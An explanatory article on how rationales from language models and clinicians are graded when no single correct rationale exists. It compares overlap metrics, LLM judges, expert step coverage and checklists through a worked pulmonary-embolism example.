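# Judging AI Reasoning When There Is No Single Correct Rationale

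## Why a single correct rationale rarely exists, and what a reasoning score must show

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give reasons with their answers. A rationale is the written reasoning that a person or model gives to support an answer, and a reasoning trace is a rationale that proceeds in steps. Researchers grade rationales because a right answer can rest on bad reasons. One method compares the rationale with a reference rationale that experts have written or approved. Other methods have graders rate the text against named criteria, or check its steps without an expert answer. Much of the evidence on these methods comes from medicine, where educators have been trying to grade reasoning under uncertainty for about half a century.

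An invented case shows the difficulty. A woman becomes breathless a few days after surgery. One calf is swollen, her blood oxygen is low, and her chest X-ray shows clear lungs. She may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, and the right next test is a CT angiogram, a scan that shows those arteries after an injection of dye. Three reasoners all order the scan. Their rationales are:

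- R, the reference: "recent surgery and a swollen calf make pulmonary embolism likely so order a CT angiogram"
- F, the flawed one: "recent surgery and a swollen calf make pulmonary embolism unlikely so order a CT angiogram"
- V, the valid alternative: "clear lungs on the film leave her low oxygen unexplained so a clot must be excluded"

F differs from R by only one word, but its reasoning is bad. Surgery and a swollen calf raise the chance of a clot, and someone who believed they lower it would have no reason to scan. V shares almost no words with R, yet a specialist could endorse it.

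### Several sound routes to one answer

R and V draw on different findings, and either set is enough to justify the scan. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) reviews several models of expert thinking, including a Bayesian one in which each finding multiplies the odds of a disease by some factor. With made-up figures, suppose the odds of a clot start at 1 to 9, a chance of 10%, and a scan is worth doing when the chance is above 15%. If surgery and the swollen calf together multiply the odds by 6, R's evidence brings them to 6 to 9, or 40%. If low oxygen with a clear film multiplies them by 4, V's evidence brings them to 4 to 9, or 31%. A reasoner who used all the findings would get to 24 to 9, about 73%, if the two sets are independent given the presence or absence of a clot, and would order the same scan.

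Reasoners also merge or skip steps. R leaves out that clots form in leg veins after surgery, break loose and travel to the lung, which an expert does not need to write down. In studies that Norman reviews, experts explaining a case used less basic science than relative novices did, probably because they had long ago condensed it into shortcuts, just as someone who has memorised 14 × 14 does not work it out again. On very hard kidney cases, however, expert nephrologists used far more basic science than novices. So the length of a rationale, or the number of mechanisms in it, is a poor guide to what its writer knows.

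Whether there is a single correct rationale also depends on the kind of inference. In a deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and a checker can go through it line by line. Clinical reasoning relies heavily on abduction, the move from a set of findings to the hypothesis that would best explain them. *Concepts and Definitions*, an overview of the subject, counts abduction as a primary means of reaching new ideas. V is almost pure abduction: pneumonia or fluid would probably have shown on the film, and a clot would explain the remaining findings. The strength of such an argument depends on which rival explanations the reasoner considered, and two careful people may have considered different ones.

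Norman concludes in a review that there is "no single, or even optimal pathway through a problem". That is a little strong, because in the same review, students who recognised a pattern and then checked it systematically were about 10% more accurate than those who used one strategy alone. Still, most experiments that steered people towards a particular strategy found small differences or none.

### Right answers and bad reasons

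R, F and V all get full marks from an answer key because all three end in the scan. Sound and unsound reasoning can each lead to a right or wrong answer, and working doctors produce all four combinations. In *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm* (Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues, 2012), four experienced internists reviewed the records of 247 breathless patients in five Dutch hospitals. They looked for faults in the diagnostic reasoning, meaning acts or omissions that contributed to a diagnostic error or could have. Separately, they judged whether the diagnosis was wrong, missed or late.

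| Combination | In the running case | Records in Zwaan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | R or V | 78 |
| Right answer, unsound reasoning | F | 135 |
| Wrong answer, sound reasoning | Her chart wrongly lists a severe allergy to the dye, so the doctor picks another scan | 6 |
| Wrong answer, unsound reasoning | "A swollen calf makes a clot unlikely, so send her home" | 28 |

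The diagnosis was right in 213 records and wrong in 34, but these counts don't show how many records in each group had faulty reasoning. Of the 213 with a right diagnosis, 63% had at least one fault. The diagnosis was wrong in 17% of the records with a fault and 7% of those without, so the outcome carries some information about the reasoning, but it is weak evidence for judging a single rationale.

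The figure of 135 probably overstates the amount of bad reasoning. The researchers set a low threshold for a fault and judged doctors against an "optimal" diagnostic process agreed on by seven recently retired internists, which is itself a kind of reference rationale. One doctor had not checked for pulsus paradoxus, an exaggerated fall in blood pressure on breathing in, and explained that they had never considered it an important factor. The researchers counted this as a mistake, but it may have been a V instead. When two reviewers independently read the same 25 records, they agreed on whether there was a fault in 76% of them, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. It was 0.51 for whether the diagnosis was wrong. In the reviewers' favour, they stood by 553 of the 565 faults they had identified after hearing the doctors' explanations.

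Sound reasoning can end in a wrong answer, though this is rarer. In one of the Dutch records, the patient had an uncommon lung inflammation that is hard to detect, and the doctors did everything properly but found it a week late. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, examined 100 diagnostic errors and attributed seven to "no fault" causes alone. Their cases came from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, so that figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary practice.

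F is particularly hard to catch with an answer key because its false premise still leads to the right scan. By contrast, one of the Dutch doctors thought an embolism not very likely and skipped a scan that the reviewers considered necessary, so a check on the action would also catch the mistaken belief. The same is true of an example in which *From Small to Large* (2026) compares two Qwen models' outputs on one medical exam question. Both explanations are fluent, confident and of the same length, but they differ on one anatomical fact, and the model that has it wrong picks the wrong option.

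Answer keys can also miss good reasoning. In *CLExEval* (2026), physicians annotated 200 model traces on 40 rare cases. The paper reports a 68.6% mismatch between reasoning and output, where the correct diagnosis appeared in the trace but not in the final answer.

### What a score might be about

Norman argues that because many sound paths lead to the solution, closely scrutinizing the path taken on one or two problems is "misguided", and examiners would do better to count correct outcomes on many short problems. This is good advice for examiners, who are assessing a student. But it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust F, because that person needs to assess the text itself.

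A score for a rationale might assess the soundness of the text, the competence of the reasoner, or the process that produced the answer. A rationale is sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion. A grader who knows medicine can determine whether F is sound from the sentence and the patient's findings.

Competence is harder to get at, because F could be a typing slip by an excellent doctor and R could come straight out of a textbook. One case tells an examiner very little. Norman reports that success on one clinical problem typically correlates with success on another at only 0.1 to 0.3. What this costs can be worked out from Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far the items of a test rise and fall together. For k cases, equally variable and with an average correlation of r, it is

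α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.2 an examiner needs 16 cases to reach an alpha of 0.8. With r at 0.1 the number is 36.

A rationale can be sound without describing how the answer was reached. Suppose the ward has a rule that every breathless surgical patient gets a scan, and the doctor follows the rule and then writes R in the notes. R is sound and the doctor may be very able, but R is not how the decision came about. How far a stated rationale reflects the process behind the answer is its faithfulness, and reading the text more closely will not reveal it. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) separates faithfulness from the quality of the stated reasoning. A correct answer with invalid reasoning should score poorly, as F should, but a good score does not show that the reasoning caused the answer. To show that, researchers would have to alter the evidence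 or the reasoning and see whether the output changes. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) likewise covers only "expressed" reasoning, which is what a response shows on the page.

### Medicine's trouble with the definition

Medical educators faced the same ambiguity long before language models. Young, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping clinical reasoning literature across the health professions*, collected 625 papers from 1968 to 2014 and found 110 other terms for clinical reasoning. Only 37% of the papers used the phrase "clinical reasoning". The team agreed on how to classify 65 of the other terms, which covered the skills reasoning needs, how well someone performs it, its process, its outcome, its context and its purpose. Some of these categories match the distinction between competence and process. When pairs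 of reviewers rechecked which papers belonged in the study, their initial agreement ranged from 14% to 71%. The team attributed this partly to the reviewers' differing ideas of what clinical reasoning is.

Even within medicine, the same word can mean different things. In one surgical study, "judgment" meant respect for tissue, which the researchers measured by the force a surgeon applied; elsewhere it means sound decision making. Gordon, Rencic and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, written after their large scoping review (a survey that maps a scattered literature) of ways to assess clinical reasoning. They ask each author to state which definition is in use, and whether the test treats reasoning as a process, an outcome or both, without asking for one correct definition.

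The methods in that literature range from written knowledge exams through simulated encounters to observation of trainees at work, and they assess different parts of clinical reasoning. Stations with actors playing patients can test how a student gathers information and lists possible diagnoses. Concept maps, which are diagrams a student draws to link ideas, are better suited to showing how the student frames the problem. Gruppen (2017), in *Clinical Reasoning*, notes that each method addresses one component of clinical reasoning and rests on its own assumptions about what clinical reasoning is. A model that does well on one method has therefore done well only on the component that method tests.

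### Validity as an argument

Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, treat validity as a hypothesis about a particular use of a test's scores, which evidence can support or undermine but never finally prove. People often call a test "validated" as though validity were a property of the test itself. Cook and Hatala draw a comparison with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because PSA levels are often raised in healthy men, which leads to needless biopsies, but it remains useful for following patients after treatment. Similarly, Gordon and colleagues point out that evidence showing an exam identifies students fit to pass a paediatrics placement would not justify using it to license paediatricians.

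The evidence usually comes under five headings, which go back to the psychologist Samuel Messick. The right-hand column applies them to the running case.

| Source of evidence | What it asks | For scores given to R, F and V |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the cases and criteria match the reasoning of interest? | Experts check that the criteria leave room for V |
| Response process | Do test-takers and graders do what the designer intended? | Graders think aloud, to show whether they noticed "unlikely" in F |
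| Internal structure | Do scores hang together across items and graders? | Two graders mark the same rationales |
| Relations to other variables | Do scores move with other measures as expected? | Specialists' rationales outscore those of new students |
| Consequences | What good or harm comes of using the scores? | Students start to copy the wording of R |

Cook and Hatala find a list like this inadequate because it does not show where to begin. They prefer a scheme by Michael Kane, another measurement specialist, which follows the chain of inferences from a performance to a decision. Say a hospital wants to let a model suggest tests because the model's rationales average 8 out of 10. The scoring inference is that the 8 captures the quality of those rationales, and it fails if graders marked V down for being unlike R. Generalization extends the score from these cases to similar ones. Extrapolation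 goes from test cases to real patients, and the last inference, called implications, goes from performance on real patients to the decision to let the model suggest tests. The hospital should focus on whichever inference looks weakest. *The interpretation-use argument* defends Kane's approach but acknowledges that critics have called it too flexible to be practical.

Extrapolation tends to be hard to support. *Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making*, which applies Kane's scheme to a test on diagnosing cerebral palsy, cites research linking doctors' scores on high-stakes exams of a similar type to later complaints to medical regulators. But it found no earlier reviews with studies that tied scores after a teaching programme to future practice or patients' outcomes. Many tests have much less support. Few of the papers in the scoping review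 by Gordon and colleagues used an explicit validity framework or offered any validity evidence.

Researchers often report reliability, the consistency of scores across cases, graders or occasions. Two measures of it are Cronbach's alpha and the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the rationales rather than from graders or error. Both provide evidence about internal structure in Messick's list and generalization in Kane's chain, but a high value on either does not support the scoring inference, because two graders who always mark V down for departing from R would agree perfectly.

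## Scoring by word and meaning overlap with a reference text

A program that compares every rationale with R would be perfectly consistent, since the same two texts always produce the same score. Such programs use an overlap metric, a formula that scores a text by how many words, word sequences or word meanings it shares with a reference text. Researchers built the best-known ones for tasks where a reference text makes sense. BLEU (2002) and METEOR (2005) grade a machine translation against a human one, and the measures in *ROUGE* (2004) grade a computer's summary against human-written ones.

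Researchers later applied overlap formulas to rationales. Some sets of reasoning problems already included human explanations, so researchers could use these as references for scoring a model's explanation. *SOCREVAL* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) describes this as the traditional way to evaluate reasoning traces, but notes that the human-written trace "may not be unique".

### Shared words

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it takes the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and then the geometric mean of the four shares. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, and a penalty lowers the score of very short texts. F has 15 words, and 14 of them match R. So do 12 of its 14 word pairs, 10 of its 13 runs of three and 8 of its 12 runs of four. It is as long as R, so there is no penalty:

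BLEU = (14/15 × 12/14 × 10/13 × 8/12)^(1/4) = 0.80

V shares the words "so" and "a" with R but no pair of neighbouring words, so its BLEU is 0. People usually pool the counts over a whole test set, and a smoothed version for single sentences would give V slightly more than 0.

ROUGE-L allows gaps. It finds the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order. If that list has L words, the reference m and the candidate n, then

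precision = L / n and recall = L / m

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (m + n)

The reference R and the unsound rationale F have 15 words each and share a subsequence of 14, so F scores 28/30, or 0.93. The sound rationale V has 16 words and shares a subsequence of 2 with R, so it scores 4/31, or 0.13, about a seventh of F's score.

R's own argument also scores lower if the writer puts the conclusion first, as in "order a CT angiogram because recent surgery and a swollen calf make pulmonary embolism likely".

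| Rationale | Sound? | Words shared with R in order | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | No | 14 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| R with the conclusion first | Yes | 10 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| V | Yes | 2 | 0.13 | 0 |

Word order matters in a rationale because it often shows what is a reason for what, but neither ROUGE-L nor BLEU handles it well. Lin (2004) explained ROUGE-L in a talk using the reference "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" shares three of the four words in order. "The gunman kill police" still shares two, although it reverses who killed whom. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues point out in *BERTScore* (2019) that BLEU only mildly penalises changing "A because B" to "B because A" when A and B are long phrases.

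METEOR also starts from shared single words, but when a word has no exact match, it accepts words with the same stem, such as "running" and "run", and then synonyms and paraphrases from stored lists. If a list paired "clot" with "embolism", V would have three matching words instead of two, and its plain F1 would be 6/31, or 0.19, which is still a failing mark. The lists can also miss ordinary paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues motivate their own metric with an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars", and both BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

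### Shared meanings

That metric, BERTScore, is for translations and image captions. It relies on BERT, an early language model, or one of its relatives, to turn each word into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the word and on the sentence around it. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the words are, and has a maximum of 1. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. For a reference with words x₁ to xₘ and a candidate with words y₁ to yₙ,

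recall = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

and the score is again the F1 of the two.

This is kinder to V, because "clot" can now pair with "embolism" and "lungs" with "pulmonary". Suppose, with made-up figures, that the best matches between V and R average 0.85. V then scores 0.85 instead of 0.13. But F has an identical partner for 14 of its 15 words, and "unlikely" will pair with "likely". BERT learns its vectors from the company words keep, and those two keep much the same company. If their similarity is also 0.85 and the other pairs are at 1, F scores 14.85/15, or 0.99. Even if the two words had nothing in common, F would score 0.93. (The real figures would be a little lower, because changing one word slightly shifts the vectors of its neighbours.)

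V's 0.85 also looks better than it is, because unrelated sentences can get high raw scores. Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average raw score of a million random sentence pairs. If b were 0.8, V's score would drop to 0.25, but F's only to 0.95.

An optional weighting gives rare words more influence. A word's weight is −log of the share of reference texts that contain it. If half the reference rationales in a medical test contain "likely" and one in a hundred contains "angiogram", the weights are 0.69 and 4.6. The weighting would then give the medical nouns that F copies from R more influence than the one word that F gets wrong.

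BLEURT instead learns how to score. It is a BERT model trained first on altered sentences and then on human ratings of translations, and it reads the reference and the candidate together and outputs one number. Such a model could in principle learn that one "not" matters more than ten shared nouns. But Zhang and colleagues warn that metrics trained on human ratings may transfer poorly to new domains, and clinical rationales differ greatly from translated news stories.

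In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested how well these metrics detect a negation. They took human-written traces, altered half of them, in one condition by negating a step, and checked whether the altered traces scored lower. They measured this with Somers' D, which is the share of pairs of altered and unaltered traces that a metric orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly, so 0 is no better than guessing. On five datasets, ROUGE-L scored between 0.003 and 0.12, and BERTScore between 0.01 and 0.05. BLEURT did a little better, with a high of 0.26. A model trained to detect contradictions reached 0.86 on one dataset but only 0.22 on competition maths.

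In those runs, though, the metrics compared each trace with the text of the problem. When Golovneva and colleagues used reference traces, ROUGE-L and BERTScore each got a perfect 1 in every dataset on the kind of alteration they detected best. That score was easy to get because the unaltered half of the traces were the references themselves. A metric only had to detect that something had changed, and V would have failed the same test.

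### More than one reference

The usual fix is to collect several reference rationales, score the candidate against each and keep the highest score. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, explain that many tasks need several references because people can express the same information in many ways, none necessarily better than the others.

If the hospital adds V to its references, V scores 1, and a close paraphrase of V will also score well. But F still matches R at 0.93. Adding references can never lower F's score, because the score is F's best match with any reference and R is still in the set.

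It also leaves the next unexpected rationale with a low score, as V had before. An example is W, "missing a clot could kill her and the scan carries little risk so do it now". W is based on the harm each of the two possible mistakes could do, which is why the threshold for scanning was as low as 15%. A specialist who already thought a clot possible could endorse it. W has 16 words, and its longest common subsequence with each of R and V is 2 words, so its best ROUGE-L score is 4/31, or 0.13, the same as V's original score.

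Experts could add W as well, but they can't list in advance every rival explanation that a reasoner might consider. Some of the variation is only in presentation. Five independent findings can come in 120 orders, and a metric that is less strict about order than ROUGE-L can allow for much of that. A new route is harder to score because it includes content that none of the references contain. A finite set of references can cover the common routes, which may be enough for a narrow exam question, but it can't show that a rationale outside the set is wrong.

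Zhang and colleagues mention a variant of BLEU that also uses negative references, which are texts that people have marked as bad. F could be one of these, and a metric could then lower the score of any text close to it. This is the only version of the repair that addresses F, but experts would have to anticipate the bad arguments as well as the good ones.

Ito and colleagues add that evaluation suffers when references are few or poor, and that good ones are expensive. Golovneva and colleagues found that anonymous crowd workers could not label reasoning errors accurately even when paid more than $30 an hour. Their experts needed about two and a half minutes per trace just to mark existing reasoning.

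### Comparison with human ratings

Golovneva and colleagues also had five experts judge real model output, mostly from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. The experts rated each trace's overall quality from 1 to 5 and marked the errors in its steps. Two of the datasets, GSM8K (school maths problems) and e-SNLI (deciding whether one everyday sentence follows from another), came with human-written references. The table shows Somers' D between the metrics and the experts' judgements. A negative figure means that worse traces tended to get higher metric scores.

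| Metric and dataset | Overall quality | Logic errors | Missing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, GSM8K | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| BERTScore, GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| BLEURT, GSM8K | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L, e-SNLI | 0.23 | −0.35 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore, e-SNLI | 0.36 | −0.15 | 0.66 |
| BLEURT, e-SNLI | 0.22 | −0.20 | 0.61 |

Ignoring ties, a D of 0.59 means ROUGE-L ranked about 80% of the pairs in the same order as the experts. On e-SNLI that falls to about 61%, and traces with logic errors scored higher than traces without them. That last result comes from only 17 faulty traces, and the other two negative figures could easily be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that overlap detects bad logic in ordinary language.

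The maths results are surprisingly good for such a crude method. There are two likely reasons. A step such as 16 − 7 = 9 can be written in only a few ways, and each trace ends with its answer, so a trace with the wrong answer will usually differ from the reference in its numbers too. The metric may therefore be partly detecting wrong answers, which an answer key would have caught anyway. Clinical rationales are closer to e-SNLI in this respect, and F and R have the same answer.

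Golovneva and colleagues proposed a set of metrics, also called ROSCOE, as an improvement. Several of these split a trace into steps and compare each step's vector with the nearest step in the reference. The best of them reached 0.81 for overall quality on GSM8K and 0.43 on e-SNLI, so the gap between the two kinds of problem remained. The researchers also trained one of the embedding models that produce the vectors on artificially altered traces, and it became very good at detecting artificial negations. This improvement did not carry over to the errors that models actually made. On the real GSM8K traces, the best metric that used the trained model reached only 0.61, while the 0.81 came from the same model before this training.

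The main table in *ROSCOE* makes the older metrics look much worse, with ROUGE-L's correlation as low as −0.48 on one dataset. The table is easy to misread because it compares the traces with the problem text and reports only the strongest correlation across all error types. It gives little evidence of how well overlap with a good reference performs.

Evidence from medicine is more limited but supports the same conclusion. On MedThink-Bench, a set of medical questions with expert-written rationales, correlations between text-similarity metrics and experts' scores ranged from −0.17 to 0.45. DR.BENCH, a collection of clinical language tasks, groups six of them under diagnostic reasoning and scores them with ROUGE-L and F1. Jiang and colleagues consider DR.BENCH "helpful mainly as a warning" against taking such labels at face value. In Kane's terms, the scoring inference is missing. A high ROUGE-L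 score on DR.BENCH shows that a model's text resembles the reference text, but not that closer resemblance indicates better reasoning.

### Language models as comparers

A large language model can recognise a paraphrase that a formula misses, so one might use it for the comparison instead. Such a model, when it grades another model's output, is called an LLM judge. Bi, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *VERIFY* on visual puzzles, drawn mostly from China's civil service exams. Three annotators independently worked out the reasoning for each puzzle and settled their differences by discussion. Three LLM judges then scored, out of 10, how well the reasoning traces of OpenAI's o1 matched the human reasoning on 40 puzzles.

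o1 had solved only 6 of the 40. Its traces nevertheless averaged between 6.35 and 8.35, depending on the judge and the version of the reference. Bi and colleagues conclude that the judges relied on superficial similarity and overestimated the reasoning. The judges did notice some difference, since they gave between 7.15 and 9.85 when comparing the human reasoning with expanded versions of itself. The paper also reports that judges favoured traces that included a final choice, even though the choice was usually wrong. This was true of the two DeepSeek judges, but the third, Llama 3.3, gave slightly lower scores when the choice was there.

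Part of the problem was that the researchers asked the judges how well two traces aligned. A trace can align with nearly all of the reference and still fail at the step that matters, much as F does. The researchers also compared the judges' scores with the number of correct answers and had no human grades for the 40 traces, so the study does not show how large the overestimate was. Newer judges would probably notice more, but a judge asked only about alignment will still give V a low score despite its good reasoning.

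### Where overlap scores still help

Overlap metrics work well for judging translation, the task they came from. Zhang and colleagues compared them with human judgements from a 2018 translation competition. Of the seven languages paired with English, all except Turkish had a correlation of at least 0.94 between BLEU and those judgements in both directions. Those figures are for whole systems, averaged over many sentences, and a translator has little freedom over what to say. The metrics are similarly useful for comparing two versions of a model on a task where the reference determines the content, such as copying a diagnosis and drug doses into a discharge summary.

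For rationales, overlap scoring is most promising as a way to find omissions. In every row of the table of expert judgements, the metric did better on missing steps than on logic errors or overall quality. A rationale that omits a step usually lacks that step's words and meanings too, and even a crude count can detect that. The count doesn't show whether the argument needed the step, though, and a team that used low scores to decide which rationales an expert should read would send V for review and let F through.

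## Scoring by coverage of steps that experts wrote down

Overlap metrics work best when a rationale leaves something out. A more direct way to find omissions is to have experts list the steps a good argument needs, then have a grader, either a person or an LLM judge, mark which ones the rationale contains. Step coverage is the share of listed steps that the grader finds. The grader reads for meaning, so a paraphrase earns full credit and the order of the steps doesn't matter.

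For the breathless patient, experts who had R in mind might list these steps:

1. Recent surgery raises the chance of a clot.
2. A swollen calf suggests a clot in the leg.
3. Together they make a pulmonary embolism likely.

R covers all three. The surgery and the calf appear in F, but as reasons an embolism is unlikely, so a careful grader gives it 0 out of 3, a big improvement on ROUGE-L, which gave it 0.93. But V also gets 0 out of 3 because its evidence, her low oxygen and clear lungs, isn't on the list, so step coverage can't distinguish V from F.

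### MedThink-Bench

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, applied this method to MedThink-Bench, their set of 500 medical questions that need several steps of reasoning. The questions come from ten public collections and cover ten domains, including pathology, treatment, and policy and ethics. Two physicians independently wrote out the reasoning for each question as a list of steps, and a third settled any disagreement. Twelve models then answered the questions and explained their answers.

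The LLM judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It received the question, the model's whole rationale and one expert step at a time, and decided whether the rationale supported that step. The score is

coverage = (expert steps that the rationale supports) / (expert steps listed)

and a model's overall score is its average over the 500 questions. Since the judge compares each step with the whole rationale, a model loses nothing by spreading one expert step over three sentences.

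Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a man who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke develops a fever, a cough with pus and a new shadow on his chest X-ray. The question asks for the most likely microbe. The experts listed three steps: his temperature and blood count suggest a bacterial infection, the timing suggests he caught pneumonia in hospital, and the most common cause in a patient like him is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama-3.3-70B covered the first two steps but chose a different bacterium, so it scored 2/3.

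Every step counts equally, so the model lost only a third of the marks for missing the step that decided the answer. It also described a white cell count of 8,900 as slightly raised, although that is normal, and lost no marks for the mistake. The experts' third step is open to question too, because it treats this as "early-onset" pneumonia, a term doctors usually keep for pneumonia that starts in the first four days or so in hospital.

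### How much the agreement with experts shows

Ten medical experts also scored the models' rationales. Zhou and colleagues compared the experts' scores with the judge's scores, the scores the same judge gave without the expert steps, and five overlap metrics. They calculated the correlation separately for each model. They also ranked the twelve models by each method and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

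| Scoring method | Correlation with experts' scores | Kendall's tau with experts' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with the expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| LLM judge without them | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Overlap metrics | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

Twelve models make 66 pairs. If there were no ties, the judge with the steps ordered 62 of them as the experts did (a tau of 0.88), and the judge without the steps matched the experts on 35 (a tau of 0.06), about as many as guessing would. The judge with the steps took 52 minutes and cost less than a dollar per model, while the experts needed about 62 hours.

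However, the judge and the experts were probably grading against the same list. In one passage of the paper, the experts decide for themselves how many steps a question needs and count how many of those the rationale contains. In another, they check whether "each annotated reasoning step" is present. According to an earlier version of the paper by Zhou and colleagues, the same ten people wrote the steps and graded the rationales. So even if the first passage is accurate, the graders' idea of the necessary steps was probably close to the list.

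Part of the agreement is therefore built in. If a model wrote V, the judge and experts looking for the same steps would all give it a score of 0. The study shows that a cheap model can check rationales for listed steps much as experts would, which could save them a lot of time, but it doesn't show that covering more steps means better reasoning. To test that, specialists who had never seen the list would have to rate the same rationales for soundness.

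The judge without the experts' steps was at a disadvantage, because it had to estimate how many steps each question needed and then count the ones it found. It gave every model an average between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. A stronger judge might have done better without the list. The comparison with overlap metrics is fairer, because those metrics also used the experts' rationales and still did badly.

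A judge model's strength matters even when it has the experts' list of steps. Zhou and colleagues had ten models judge the same set of rationales written by Llama-3.3-70B. The seven larger judges gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, but the three small Llama models gave between 0.70 and 0.89. A judge that accepted every step would give 1, so the small models seem to accept steps too readily. GPT-4o-mini also made such mistakes. In one case, it gave credit for an idea that the rationale had raised tentatively and later rejected.

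### Credit for everything, penalties for nothing

Step coverage measures recall, like the recall half of ROUGE-L, but it doesn't measure precision. Adding statements to a rationale never lowers its score, even if they are wrong. If R also included the claims that an embolism is an infection and that the patient needs antibiotics, it would still cover 3 of 3 steps. A model can therefore raise its score by writing down everything that might be on the list.

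This may help explain an odd result in MedThink-Bench. OpenAI's o3 answered 69% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. MedGemma-27B, a much smaller model from Google, answered only 38% correctly, but both the experts and the judge gave its reasoning the highest score. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to right answers with bad reasons and wrong answers with partly good ones, but it would also appear if MedGemma spelled out more of the intermediate steps than o3 did. On the overlap metric BLEURT, o3 scored lowest and MedGemma highest, so their styles probably did differ. Examiners who assess doctors have met a similar problem with experienced ones.

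### Checklists and experienced doctors

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move through a series of stations. At each one, an examiner marks them as they deal with a simulated patient or a practical task. The examiner may tick off a checklist of actions, such as asking whether the patient smokes, or give a global rating, which is an overall judgement on a scale. Checklists became popular because they seemed more objective.

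Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with global ratings using 53 trainee surgeons, who carried out simulated operations at eight stations. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while another gave only a global rating. Cronbach's alpha across the stations was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for the ratings that followed a checklist and 0.85 for the ratings alone. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the trainees' level of training, and adding the global ratings raised this to 71%. The stations tested surgical technique, so the results may not apply to reasoning.

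Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) found in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* that experienced family doctors did better than students and residents (doctors in specialist training) on global ratings, but worse on checklists. The usual explanation is that experienced doctors need fewer questions to reach a diagnosis, and each question on the checklist earns a mark.

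That study used only two stations, both in psychiatry. Wood and Pugh studied 27 stations with residents in their first four years of internal medicine training. At 13 stations, checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training. Ratings rose while checklist scores did not at only one station. So checklists can often track growing skill among trainees. But Wood and Pugh did not include fully trained doctors, the group that lost marks at the psychiatry stations, so the original finding may still hold for them.

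Other evidence is less favourable to checklists. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* reports that checklist scores for 144 candidates on an emergency-care course correlated at only 0.19 with their global ratings. The global ratings correlated at 0.27 with a knowledge test, while the checklist scores correlated with it at 0.14, which was not statistically significant. The checklist was also the least reliable of the three formats in the study, which would by itself weaken its correlations. *Competence by Design* reports that Canadian specialist examinations with a practical or oral part have moved from checklists to global ratings, and argues that rewarding completeness suits junior learners better than candidates for certification.

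In a related finding, called the intermediate effect, medical students recall more details from a case than experts do. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* links this to students' attempts to explain each symptom from its causes. They do this because they don't yet recognise patterns of symptoms, and they lack the shortcuts that Norman describes in experts.

A list with a student's level of detail will therefore favour rationales that spell out as much as a student would. Suppose the experts added two steps to their list for the breathless patient, that clots form in leg veins after surgery and that they can break loose and travel to the lung. R's score would drop from 3/3 to 3/5, although its writer almost certainly knows both facts.

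How much this matters depends partly on the instructions. In *'Tell me what you know'*, researchers asked participants to type everything they knew about a disease, and the number of condensed ideas in their answers did not increase with years of training. The paper cites earlier work in which experienced people spelled out their shortcuts when they had to explain a concept. A model can probably do the same. If it will be scored on every step, it is only fair to tell it so before it writes its rationale.

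### Marking only the decisions that matter

Another solution is to shorten the list. A key-feature problem describes a case and gives marks only for the critical steps in handling it. For the breathless patient, the key feature might be ordering a scan that can show a clot. An expert who skips the explanation loses no marks. R and V get full marks, but so does F, as it would with an answer key.

Key-feature problems suit examinations with many cases. *The predictive validity of a situational judgement test and multiple-mini interview* describes an Australian examination for family doctors that has 26 of them in three hours. *Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making* cites alphas between 0.7 and 0.9 for examinations of 25 to 40 cases. By the formula for alpha given earlier, an alpha of 0.8 over 30 cases corresponds to an average correlation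 between cases of only about 0.12, so the reliability comes from the number of cases.

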